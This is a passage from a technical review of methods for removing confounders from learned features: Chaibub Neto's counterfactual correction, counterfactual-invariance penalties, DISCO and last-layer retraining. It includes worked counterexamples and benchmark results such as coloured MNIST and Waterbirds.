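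An inaccurate coefficient brings back some of the instability. If the user in the worked example subtracted 0.4C instead of 0.5C, the error would be 0.24 before the reversal and 0.38 after it. This correction is still much better than none, but the error is no longer constant. Noisy measurements of the confounder can produce such a coefficient. In their own model, Pfeuffer and colleagues find that measurement noise leaves a bias between the bias with full control and the bias with none, and that more data does not remove it.

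Chaibub Neto also makes an argument that does not depend on linearity or squared error. If the features are any function of the label, the confounder and noise, then so are the predictions, and a model's expected performance on any measure can change with the distribution of the confounder. When the corrected features are a function of the label and noise alone, expected performance depends only on how those two are distributed. This holds for every learner, including deep networks, but it assumes that such features can be computed.

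## Why the linear proofs do not bind a nonlinear model

A deep network is nonlinear as a whole, but its last step is a logistic regression on the learned features. Chaibub Neto argues that the linear correction can be used on networks because of this last step.

### The argument from the last layer

If a network with a softmax output classifies accurately, its learned features must fit a logistic regression well, however complicated the relation between pixels and label. Chaibub Neto calls this the "linear modeling step" and concludes that simple linear models are enough to adjust the learned features. He points out that nobody chooses how the variables in a medical table arise, and a linear model may describe them badly, whereas a network transforms the raw data to suit a model that the user chose in advance.

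In one case the argument works exactly. Code the label as 0 or 1, and suppose that within each combination of label and confounder a feature follows a bell curve with variance σ² around μ + β_Y Y + β_C C. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of label 1 as

(β_Y / σ²) × (X − β_C C − μ − β_Y / 2) + log [P(Y = 1 | C) / P(Y = 0 | C)].

The first term depends on the feature only through X − β_C C, which is X*. The second term is the association between label and confounder, the part that an association shift changes. A classifier trained on X* keeps the first term and replaces the second with the overall log-odds of the label, as the user wants.

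Additive features of this kind therefore produce a logistic regression. The argument for deep networks needs the converse, that a good logistic regression implies additive features, which is false. A logistic regression describes how the label's probability depends on the features, P(Y | X), while the correction depends on how the average feature varies with label and confounder, E[X | Y, C]. A network can learn features that make P(Y | X) logistic without making E[X | Y, C] additive.

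With two classes, the average of any feature is a linear function of the label, because a straight line passes through any two points. A linear association between features and labels therefore does not show whether the confounder adds the same amount in both classes, which is the question that matters.

Chaibub Neto claims only that the corrected predictions are free of the confounder or at least less affected by it. He concedes that where a linear regression fits badly, the associations it misses can remain in the residuals, which become part of X*. In his paper on residualisation, he says that nonlinear learners need more research.

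### A unit that responds only to red high digits

A constructed example with the same proportions as Chaibub Neto's coloured digits shows how the correction can fail. In that dataset, the digits 0 to 4 have label 0 and are mostly green, and the digits 5 to 9 have label 1 and are mostly red. Suppose one learned feature equals 1 for red digits with label 1 and 0 for everything else, like the earlier feature that responded only to cows on grass.

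Such a unit is easy to build. Each of the 16 units in the last hidden layer of Chaibub Neto's network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the layer below supplied the label Y and colour C as separate signals, with red coded as 1, a unit that computed Y + C − 1 and replaced negative values with zero would behave exactly this way.

This feature alone identifies the label in 99% of the training images, so it meets the premise of the last-layer argument. Regressing it on label and colour gives β_Y = 0.5 and β_C = 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.5 from the feature's value for every red image.

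| Label and colour | Share in training | Share when 10% match | X | X* | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, green | 49% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, red | 1% | 45% | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, green | 1% | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, red | 49% | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A classifier that predicts label 1 when X* exceeds 0.25 is right for 99% of the training images. Its accuracy falls to 55% when only 10% of the images have the colour that was usual for their label in training. A classifier that used the raw feature with a cut-off of 0.5 would make the same predictions, so the correction has not changed the decision rule.

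The user would not have detected the interaction from the variance explained, the usual measure of fit. The additive regression explains 98% of the feature's variance because it is off by only 0.01 in the two common cells, and the two cells where it is off by 0.49 are rare. A stronger association between label and confounder leaves fewer examples that could reveal an interaction.

Adding an interaction term would fix the regression, but the correction still wouldn't work on a new image, because the amount to subtract would depend on the image's unknown label.

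The failure is partly due to the unit rather than the subtraction. The unit outputs 0 for every green digit, so no adjustment of this one feature could tell green digits apart, though a real network might have other units that could. The failure also depends on where the subtraction takes place. Before the cut-off at zero, the unit's sum is Y + C − 1, so subtracting C there would leave Y − 1, which has no colour term.

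Chaibub Neto's recommended check would catch this failure because he applies it to the predictions rather than to X*. The partial correlation between X* and colour, given the label, is zero, as with the cows on grass. In the predictions, colour matters only for high digits, so nothing cancels its effect and the partial correlation is about 0.7.

### A confounder that changes only the spread

A confounder can also affect a feature without changing its average. Suppose a feature is equally often +1 and −1 on green images and equally often +2 and −2 on red ones, whatever the digit. Its average is zero for all four combinations of color and digit, so β_C is zero and X* equals X.

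A linear classifier cannot use this feature, but a learner that can square it recovers the colour perfectly. If that learner guessed the label from the colour, it would score 98% in training and 10% once only a tenth of the colours match the label. The weakness therefore matters when a nonlinear model uses the corrected features. That model could be a decision tree, like those that exploited residualised features in the experiments of Hamdan and colleagues, or the later layers of a network if the user corrects an earlier one, as Lu and colleagues do.

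Even with a linear output layer, Chaibub Neto's check can pass a classifier whose accuracy depends on colour. Suppose a feature averages −1 for label 0 and +1 for label 1, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 0.5 on green images and 2 on red ones. A classifier with a cut-off at zero gets 2% of green images wrong and 31% of red ones. If colour varies equally within each class, as it does in the digits, the partial correlation between predictions and colour is still zero, so the check passes. Red makes a prediction of 1 less likely for images with label 1 and more likely for images with label 0, and these effects cancel.

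The harm in this second version is limited. Accuracy depends on how many images are red, not on their labels, so a pure association shift would not change accuracy. A user who suspected the problem could also estimate the spread for each colour and divide by it, which would correct differences in spread but not other differences in the shape of the distributions.

### Too few exceptions

Both examples assumed that the user knew the regression coefficients exactly. When 98% of the colours match the label, the correlation between label and colour is 0.96, and the sampling variance of β_C is about 13 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

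In Chaibub Neto's training set, each of the two rare cells has 600 images, so the standard error of β_C is tolerable, at about 0.03 residual standard deviations. With 2,000 training images in the same proportions, each rare cell would have 20 images and the standard error would be 0.16. These figures assume an additive model. Detecting an interaction requires estimating each rare cell separately, which in the smaller training set means using only 20 images per cell.

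At 100% matching, the data determine only the sum β_Y + β_C. Statistical software may drop one of the two variables. If it drops the colour, the correction subtracts nothing, and if it drops the label, the correction subtracts everything that distinguishes the classes.

This limit also applies beyond regression. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) states the requirement as overlap, meaning that every value of the confounder must occur, however rarely, with every label. It argues that without overlap, no bias mitigation method can work from observational data alone. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the requirement becomes harder to meet when a confounder has many values. A patient's other diseases or medications may form hundreds of categories, most of them rare, and the rarest category that the analysis needs limits how much data the user can balance.

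### Invariance as a property of the predictor

Subtraction is one way to make predictions ignore a confounder. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from how the finished predictor should behave in a stress test, where someone changes an irrelevant part of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. If a model predicts star ratings from film reviews, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" should not change the predicted rating, even though the new name suggests a romance instead of a comedy.

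Write X(c) for the input as it would have been if the confounder had been set to c and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(c)) = f(X(c′))

for any two values c and c′, apart from cases that have probability zero. When the linear model is correct, Chaibub Neto's classifier has this property, because X(c) − β_C c equals μ + β_Y Y + W for every c. It achieves this by taking the confounder as a second input. The predictors that Veitch and colleagues consider see only X, and must find something in it that the confounder does not affect.

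Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so the definition does not yield a direct test. Veitch and colleagues derived a condition that ordinary data can test. They proved that in anticausal prediction, the predictions of a counterfactually invariant predictor must be independent of the confounder given the label:

f(X) ⫫ C | Y

An invariant predictor can use only the parts of the input that the confounder does not affect. In the causal diagram, these parts are connected to the confounder only through the label, so the predictions must be independent of the confounder once the label is fixed. For example, among films with the same star rating, the predicted ratings for comedies and romances must have the same distribution. This requirement rules out both linear and nonlinear dependence within each class.

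The condition changes when the input causes the label. For example, the text of a product review influences how many readers mark it as helpful. If a common cause links a review's sentiment to its helpfulness, and there is no selection effect, invariant predictions must be independent of sentiment across all reviews, not just among those with the same label. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so the user has to know whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

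Veitch and colleagues turned the anticausal condition into a penalty that they add to the training loss. For a binary label and confounder it is

MMD(P(f(X) | C = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | C = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | C = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | C = 1, Y = 1)),

multiplied by a constant λ that sets its strength. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The penalty would therefore register both the unit that responds only to red high digits and the predictions that differ only in spread. It requires the confounder's value during training but not in use.

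To test it, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on Amazon reviews of clothing. They added letters to "the" and "a" to mark the value of an artificial confounder, which agreed with the label in 30% of the training reviews. They then reversed the marking in each review. With the best setting of the penalty, the predicted label changed in only 1.4% of reviews. When they instead penalised overall dependence, which is the wrong condition for these data, the predicted label changed in at least 2.8% of reviews at every setting, and accuracy fell. In a second experiment, with the reviewer's sentiment as confounder and the product category as label, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

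Models with the right penalty did somewhat worse on data like their training data because they no longer exploited the association. When Veitch and colleagues made the penalty too strong in a task about the logical relation between two sentences, the model gave the same answer for every input, which satisfies the independence condition perfectly.

### What passing the test guarantees

Veitch and colleagues call the condition necessary but not sufficient. It compares distributions of predictions, whereas invariance concerns each individual case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how much weaker the condition can be than invariance.

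This example adapts one of theirs to the coloured digits. Half of the images, chosen by coin toss, carry a faint mark. A classifier predicts 1 for red images without the mark and for green images with it, and 0 otherwise. Within each class, it predicts 1 for half of the red images and half of the green images, so its predictions are independent of colour given the label. But recolouring any image flips its prediction.

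Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a binary prediction would stay the same if the confounder changed. Among discrete causal models that satisfy the conditions, those with an invariant outcome have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost surely not be one of them.

They also prove that, for almost all discrete models, an invariant function can use only variables that the confounder does not affect. If the confounder affects every variable, the function must be constant. Whether something similar holds for continuous variables is an open question, but the result helps explain why exact additivity matters so much to Chaibub Neto's correction. The correction uses features that the confounder affects, and it can do so only because he assumes that the effect is the same amount in every case.

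The result about bounds applies when the independence test is used alone. A classifier's accuracy adds information, as the arithmetic in Fawkes and Evans's example implies. They sort cases into four types: cases that always receive a 0, cases that always receive a 1, cases whose prediction follows the confounder and cases whose prediction opposes it. If a share p of cases receives a 0 at each value of the confounder, and p is below one half, then at least 1 − 2p of the cases are invariant.

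For the images with label 1, this means that if 5% of the red ones and 5% of the green ones wrongly receive a 0, and nothing else links colour to the features within the class, then recolouring can change the prediction for at most 10% of them. An accurate classifier that passes the test therefore cannot be far from invariant. The classifier with the faint marks can be as far from invariant as possible because it is right only half the time.

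Surviving an association shift does not require invariance in each case anyway. A classifier's accuracy is

Σ P(Y = y, C = c) × P(correct | Y = y, C = c),

summed over all combinations of label and confounder. If the predictions are independent of the confounder given the label, the second factor depends only on y, and the sum reduces to

Σ P(Y = y) × P(correct | Y = y).

The association between label and confounder no longer appears. An association shift would therefore not harm the classifier with the faint marks, though that classifier would be useless. If the marks became more common, its predictions would start to depend on colour, but that would change P(X | C, Y), which an association shift leaves fixed. Consistent with this, Fawkes and Evans prove that conditional independence is equivalent to invariance of the distribution of predictions when the right variables are held fixed.

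Kavak and colleagues prove that independence given the label is sufficient for what they call causal stability, a condition on probabilities only, not individual cases. They assume that no unobserved variable links the input to the label, and they note that a constant predictor is also causally stable.

Stronger assumptions can close the gap. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, study the case where the confounder is a protected attribute such as race, so counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness. Suppose selection alone links the label and the attribute, as in the photographs of cows and camels, and the part of the input affected by the attribute gives no further information about the label once the attribute is known. Then conditional independence and counterfactual fairness are equivalent,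 provided the variables satisfy faithfulness.

Faithfulness means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal diagram, rather than effects that happen to cancel. The classifier with the faint marks violates faithfulness because the effect of colour on marked images exactly offsets its effect on unmarked ones. Such a balance would be a remarkable coincidence in a natural process, but it would be less surprising in a network trained with a penalty on dependence, because the penalty is lower for any solution that makes the distributions match, even by cancellation.

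Anthis and Veitch's experiment does not address that worry. They built a predictor to be invariant, using income data with a simulated protected attribute, and found that it nearly passed the independence test, with a difference of 0.002 between the groups. This confirms the undisputed claim that invariance leads to independence.

### More flexible corrections and what they cost

The simplest fix is an additive model, which fits curves instead of straight lines. In Chaibub Neto's simulations, it removed confounding that linear regression had left behind, but prediction error rose where the confounding had been helping the predictions. It suits a continuous confounder such as age, whose effect may speed up late in life. It changes nothing for a confounder with two values, because a line fits two points as well as any curve. It also cannot represent an interaction between the confounder and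 the label.

In principle, penalties on the full distribution have no such blind spots. Kavak and colleagues argue that linear measures such as conditional covariance are insufficient for networks, and use conditional distance correlation instead. Among examples with similar labels, it measures whether pairs with distant predictions also tend to have distant confounder values. Under mild conditions, it is zero only if predictions and confounder are independent given the label. Unlike MMD in the form above, it works for continuous labels and for several confounders at once.

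These methods can require a lot of computation. A direct calculation for a batch of n examples needs an array of n³ numbers, or a billion for a batch of 1,000. Kavak and colleagues rearrange the algebra so that n² are enough, and their second version, DISCO_m, compares the batch with a random fifth of its members. Another approach uses kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two examples. According to *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), one kernel-based measure, HSCIC, needs three times as many regressions as the paper's own method, and two of HSCIC's regressions have to be rerun for every small batch of training data.

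Kavak and colleagues trained image networks on biased data and tested them on unbiased data. The table compares ordinary training and DISCO_m with training on unbiased data, which shows what the same network could achieve without the bias. The first two rows give R², the share of variation in the target that the predictions explain, and the others give accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Task | Biased data, no penalty | Biased data, DISCO_m | Unbiased data |
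|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes (R²) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Blurred spots (R²) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Pose of a face, varying light | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Sex from a face, skin tone as confounder | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Land birds and water birds, varying background | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The penalty closed between half and four-fifths of the gap. On the drawn shapes, Kavak and colleagues could also measure invariance directly by redrawing an image with the shape in a different place. A network trained to judge a shape's size, with a penalty for both horizontal and vertical position, hardly changed its predictions when they moved the shape. In this case at least, training did not find a solution that passed the test by cancellation. When the penalty covered only one of the two positions, the network remained somewhat sensitive to both.

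Tan and colleagues obtained much weaker results with text. Their confounder was the source of a document, such as the hospital unit that wrote a clinical note. In training, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in testing they reversed the ratio. They scored each model on the combination of label and source where it did worst, and averaged the scores over three datasets. Ordinary training reached 0.57 and a penalty based on MMD reached 0.58. An adversarial method, which trains the network to prevent a second network from identifying the source even when given the label, reached 0.56. Balancing the training data raised the score to 0.64 when they repeated rare examples and 0.65 when they discarded common ones. But when predicting deaths in hospital, the balanced models still got fewer than half of the cases right in their worst group.

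One possible reason for the difference is how the two teams chose their settings. Kavak and colleagues used unbiased validation data, which a user with only confounded data does not have. Tan and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data, and found that ordinary training failed under the reversal even at the stage of training that did best on the reversed data. The tests also differed, because the association was reversed in one and absent in the other, and a reversed association is harder to handle.

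All of these penalties require training the network itself, which Chaibub Neto's method avoids. The user also has to tune their strength, because a penalty that is too weak has little effect and one that is too strong makes the network give the same answer for every input. But the trained model does not need the confounder's value for each new example.

Continuous confounders remain difficult for both kinds of method. Tan and colleagues test only binary confounders and describe removing the effects of continuous ones as an open question. Of the five tasks in the table, DISCO_m closed the smallest share of the gap on face pose, where the confounders were the two angles of the light.

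## Simulations and the coloured-digit experiment

Chaibub Neto tested the method on simulated data, where he knew the true effects, and then on images of digits that he had coloured red or green.

### Linear simulations

The main simulation in Chaibub Neto has ten features and one confounder. In each of 1,000 replications, he drew every effect at random between −1 and 1 and generated 1,000 training examples with a covariance of 0.8 between confounder and label. He then generated nine test sets of the same size, in which the covariance fell in steps of 0.2 from 0.8 to −0.8. The effects on the features stayed the same, so only P(C, Y) changed.

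He compared the correction with no adjustment and with two baselines that change only the training data. One baseline removes the confounder's effect on the training features. The other removes the association between confounder and label, as perfect rebalancing would. He generated each baseline's training data without the effect or association in question, rather than adjusting confounded data, so the baselines' failures come from the raw test features and not from a poor adjustment.

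In one version, he kept Var(Y) at 1 and raised Var(C) from 1 to 3 across the test sets. The counterfactual features' error stayed level while the other errors changed. In the other version, he fixed Var(C) and raised Var(Y) from 1 to 3. The counterfactual features' error then changed, though less than the others did. With ten effects of this size, the error formula for linear models gives a typical rise in error from about 0.23 to 0.34.

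The simulated data satisfied every assumption of the theory, so the results were very unlikely to contradict it. They do show that 1,000 examples are enough to keep estimation error from bringing back much instability. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of β_C is about 0.05 noise standard deviations.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues ran a similar simulation with five features and added a classification task. They scored classification by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Here they also tried discarding training examples until confounder and label were balanced. The full correction was again more stable than the methods that adjusted only the training data.

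Chaibub Neto compared counterfactual features with residualised ones using two features, two confounders and 10,000 training examples. The counterfactual features never gave a larger error than the residualised ones in 1,000 simulations of a regression task, and never gave a lower accuracy in 1,000 simulations of a classification task. When he shifted the association in a simpler model with one feature, the residualised model's error varied widely across the nine test sets, while the counterfactual model's error barely changed.

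### When the regression is wrong

Chaibub Neto also simulated data that a linear regression does not fit. In the regression task, the squares of the confounders affected both the label and the features, and the square of the label affected the features. A straight line can still explain 95% of the variation in the square of a normally distributed confounder if the confounder's average is three standard deviations from zero. This falls to 67% at one standard deviation and to nothing at zero. He drew the averages at random between −3 and 3, so the linear correction had a good chance of working in some datasets and almost none in others.

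Chaibub Neto judged the result by the partial correlation between the predictions and the confounder, given the label. When the regression model was correct, the values clustered tightly around zero. With the squared effects they spread widely, and he concluded that the linear correction had left many of the predictions confounded. Additive models brought most of the values back towards zero, but the simulated effects were themselves additive, so this type of model was correct for these data. He acknowledges this and notes that effects in real data may not be additive.

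The misspecified classification task was harder because each feature depended only on products of the label and the confounders, which additive models cannot represent. The counterfactual features were still at least as accurate as the residualised ones in every simulation, which supports preferring his correction to residualisation. However, he does not report the partial correlations for this task, so it is unclear how much confounding remained.

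### The coloured digits

The image experiment comes from Chaibub Neto (2020), *Counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, a version of his paper on deep networks with a slightly different title. The experiment uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. He coloured each digit by copying its grey image into the red or green channel of a colour image. In the training set, 98% of the low digits (0 to 4, label 0) were green and 98% of the high digits (5 to 9, label 1) were red.

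The small network with 16 learned features is convolutional, so it applies the same filters all over an image. He trained it for ten passes through the data. He then tested classifiers on six test sets, in which 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the images had the colour usual for their label in training. He repeated everything 100 times, with a new random choice of which images to colour red or green.

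A classifier that used only colour would score exactly those percentages. Chaibub Neto reports his classifiers' accuracies only as box plots. Accuracy fell markedly without adjustment as fewer colours matched, but stayed high in all six test sets with the counterfactual features. When the test data had not shifted from the training data, the adjusted classifier was less accurate than the unadjusted one, because it could no longer use a colour that was right 98% of the time. It was still less accurate when 90% of the colours matched, but by a smaller margin.

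The six test sets contain less information than their number suggests. If m is the share of images with the usual colour, a classifier's expected accuracy is

m × (accuracy on usual colours) + (1 − m) × (accuracy on unusual colours).

All six results therefore lie on one straight line, apart from chance, and two accuracies determine that line.

This also gives a lower bound on how much accuracy the correction lost on usual colours. Since the corrected classifier was less accurate than the uncorrected one at m = 0.9, nine-tenths of its loss on usual colours must have exceeded one-tenth of its gain on unusual ones, so the loss was more than a ninth of the gain. For example, if the correction raised accuracy on unusual colours from 70% to 90%, it must have lowered accuracy on usual ones by more than two percentage points.

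He repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothes and shoes, which he coloured in the same way. The pattern was largely the same, but the accuracies were slightly lower and noisier.

### The comparison with rebalanced data

Chaibub Neto also retrained the network on rebalanced versions of the same 100 training sets. He added 24 randomly rotated copies of each image in the two rare combinations of label and colour, which increased each combination from 600 images to 15,000. He then randomly discarded images from the two common combinations until about 15,000 of the 29,400 in each remained.

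On average, the two approaches performed about equally well. Rebalancing was slightly better when the association had shifted little, and the counterfactual features were better when it had shifted a lot. The rebalancing method may account for part of this. The network saw 15,000 green high digits, but these were copies of only 600 drawings, so it could partly memorise them. Rebalancing also removed half of the common images from its training data.

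His correction avoids retraining the network, but refitting only the output layer on rebalanced data would take about as little computation and would not require knowing the colour of each new image. He did not include this option in the comparison.

Medical studies that use phone or sensor data commonly rebalance the test data as well. Chaibub Neto and colleagues warn that this only estimates how well a stable model could do, because patients in a new clinic will not already be matched.

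### What the partial correlation can detect

To check the correction, Chaibub Neto computed the partial correlation between the predicted probability of label 1 and the colour, given the label, in each test set. This correlation was close to zero for the counterfactual features and clearly nonzero for the unadjusted ones. He takes this as evidence that the correction effectively removed the colour's contribution.

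The check is weaker than it looks, because least squares does much of the work. For each learned feature j, the correction gives

X*ⱼ = μⱼ + β_Yj Y + Wⱼ,

where the residual Wⱼ is exactly uncorrelated with both Y and C in the training data. Now take any linear score with weights vⱼ:

s = Σ vⱼX*ⱼ = constant + (Σ vⱼβ_Yj) Y + Σ vⱼWⱼ.

The partial correlation of s and C given Y is the correlation between their residuals after linear regression on Y. The residual of s is Σ vⱼWⱼ, and the residual of C is C minus a constant and a multiple of Y. Every Wⱼ is uncorrelated with both C and Y, so the partial correlation is exactly zero.

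This holds for any weights, including random ones, whether or not the colour's effect on the features is additive. A logistic regression's log-odds are a linear score of this kind, so they pass the check automatically on the training data.

New images with a different association do not help much. In each of the six test sets, colour matches class equally often in both classes. If the regression misses an interaction, red images are left with scores that are too high in one class and too low in the other. This design gives the two errors equal weight, so the partial correlation of the log-odds is zero in all six test sets, apart from sampling error.

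Chaibub Neto checked probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the log-odds and so do not automatically give a value near zero. The check would therefore catch the constructed unit that responds only to red high digits.

The same algebra makes Chaibub Neto's earlier simulations with squared effects puzzling. Their predictions were linear scores, and the training and test data came from the same distribution, so the partial correlations should have been near zero even though the linear correction had not removed all the confounding. Sampling error may explain part of the spread he reports, because squaring a label that already depends on squares produces extreme values, which make covariances hard to estimate even from 10,000 examples.

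### One piece of evidence, not two

High accuracy under a shift and a near-zero partial correlation look like separate confirmations. In this design they are nearly the same measurement. Let δ₁ be how much more often the classifier predicts 1 for red high digits than for green ones, and δ₀ the same difference among low digits. With classes of equal size, the gap between the accuracy on usual and on unusual colours is

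(δ₁ + δ₀) / 2.

The partial covariance between the predicted labels and the colour is this quantity multiplied by m(1 − m), so if one is zero, the other is too. Chaibub Neto used probabilities instead of predicted labels, but a confident classifier's probabilities are close to its predicted labels.

The classifier described earlier, which makes far more errors on red images than on green ones and does so equally in both classes, would therefore pass both tests despite its dependence on colour. Its accuracy would be the same in all six test sets, because half of the images in each are red.

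### The random forest

Another of Chaibub Neto's experiments gives more direct evidence about what the correction leaves behind. He replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and trained it on the same kind of counterfactual features. Its accuracy still fell sharply under strong shifts, and its partial correlation moved away from zero. Two logistic regressions with penalties on large weights did better on exactly the same features. He concludes that the method needs a linear classifier.

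The random forest's accuracy changed with the association, so the corrected features still contained information about colour within each class. If they had contained only the label and noise unrelated to colour, no classifier's accuracy could have changed. The subtraction had only prevented a linear classifier from using the colour information.

The hidden units' cut-off at zero could explain this. Suppose a unit is at zero for many images of both colours. After the correction, its value for those images is still zero if they are green but −β_C if they are red. A decision tree can then separate the two groups with a single threshold, much as the trees in Hamdan and colleagues' work used tiny differences in residualised features.

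### A within-class check

A better check would look for any dependence on colour within each class. It could work as follows:

1. Take test images in which half of the colours match. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so each combination of label and colour would have about 2,500.
2. Among the low digits alone, train a flexible classifier, such as a random forest, to predict the colour from the 16 corrected features. Use half of the images for training.
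3. Compute the AUROC on the other half. A value of 0.5 means that this probe found nothing, and with these numbers chance would move it by only about 0.01.
4. Do the same for the high digits.
5. Repeat the procedure with the classifier's predicted probability as the only input.

The unit that responds only to red high digits would fail here, because its corrected value perfectly separates red low digits from green low digits, so the probe would reach an AUROC of 1.

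If the probe recovers the colour from the features but not from the predictions, the features still contain colour but the output layer does not use it. If the probe also recovers the colour from the predictions, the classifier still depends on colour. The random forest result suggests that Chaibub Neto's corrected features would still contain colour, and the classifier might also depend on it. Failing to recover the colour is weaker evidence than recovering it, because a different probe might succeed.

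The mix of images matters too. If 98% of the colours matched, each class would have only about 100 test images in the unusual colour, so a weak dependence could easily go undetected.

### Parkinson's disease

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested the method on real patients in their study of Parkinson's disease. They divided age into categories and compared performance on two test sets, one with the same association between age and disease as the training data and one with that association reversed.

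Matching, reweighting, correcting only the training features, and making no adjustment all lost more performance between the two than the full correction did. As with the digits, the scores are plotted but not given as numbers.

A small drop does not imply a good score, since a model that guessed at random would show no drop. A clinic needs to know the score on the shifted patients and how much the correction lowers the score when nothing has shifted.

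Both test sets also came from the same study as the training data. This is a sound way to isolate an association shift, because the devices and the disease's effect on movement stay the same. But it does not show how well the method would work in a new hospital, where the mechanism P(X | C, Y) might also change.

### What the digits make easy

The coloured digits suit the method partly because colour has only two values, so its effect cannot be curved. Chaibub Neto notes that the method still needs testing with more than two classes, several confounders and continuous confounders.

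He also knew every image's colour without error, because he had assigned it. In photographs of animals, many backgrounds would be neither grass nor sand.

Colour and shape are also easy to separate. The same drawing appears in one channel or the other, so a network can recover the shape by adding the two channels and the colour by comparing them. Changing the colour loses no information about the shape, whereas in a photograph tall grass can hide a cow's legs, and subtracting a constant from the learned features would not recover them.

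Finally, the network could reduce its training error by learning shape. A rule based on colour alone gets 98% of the training images right, and recognising digits helps with the remaining 1,200. If every colour had matched its label, colour alone would have been enough to fit the training data. Shape identifies the label perfectly in this version of the data. The original coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues were harder because they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which made colour a better guide than shape during training.

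Subtracting constants from the features cannot add information about shape, so the high accuracy on images with unusual colours means that this network had already learned to tell low digits from high ones, even though colour alone would have worked almost as well.

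## Whether training leaves the intended feature in the network

The network in the digit experiment had learned shape as well as colour. Other networks may not have learned the intended feature, and if they haven't, correcting the last layer cannot add it. The main test is last-layer retraining, which refits the output layer on data without the shortcut and keeps the other layers fixed.

### Refitting only the output layer

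Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on confounded data in the usual way, then replaced the output layer with a logistic regression on the learned features. They fitted the regression on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and confounder was equally common. Any improvement had to come from information already in the features. This form of rebalancing takes little compute, and Chaibub Neto left it out of his comparison.

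The experiments used four benchmarks and networks that were standard at the time, pretrained on large general datasets. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the bird in 95% of training images. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. In CivilComments, which asks whether a comment is toxic, the confounder is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives average accuracy on the training mix and accuracy in the worst group, which is the combination of label and confounder where the model was least accurate.

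| Benchmark | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Average, original | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On every benchmark, the refitted models either beat group DRO or came within about three points of it. Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and it requires the confounder's value for every training example.

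In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Worst-group accuracy was 38%, but it rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background.

They also found that the network's class scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background alone. This is encouraging for Chaibub Neto's correction, which assumes that label and confounder contribute additively. But the correction works on each learned feature separately, not on the scores. Departures from additivity in the features that cancel under the original output weights might not cancel under new ones.

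### What pretraining had already supplied

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether methods such as group DRO produce better features or just a better output layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Refitting the output layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after both output layers were refitted. With a stronger pretrained network, ordinary training plus refitting reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, both records at the time.

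Much of this success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted an output layer without training the rest on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the rest was trained too. ImageNet contains many birds, so the network already had the intended feature before any training on confounded pictures. When they started from random weights, the results were poor on Waterbirds and on satellite images, though the drop in accuracy was smaller on CelebA.

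Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence about learning under confounding. They trained networks from scratch on "dominoes", images with one picture above another. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, refitting the output layer gave almost the same accuracy as training a network without the shortcut. When it always matched, the original networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Refitting still recovered high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, where the intended feature was much harder to learn than the shortcut.

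In the clothes case, the network has learned both features, but the regression used for subtraction cannot estimate β_C from data without exceptions. A small extra set containing exceptions would be enough to estimate it, without retraining the network.

### Why the balance of the refitting data matters

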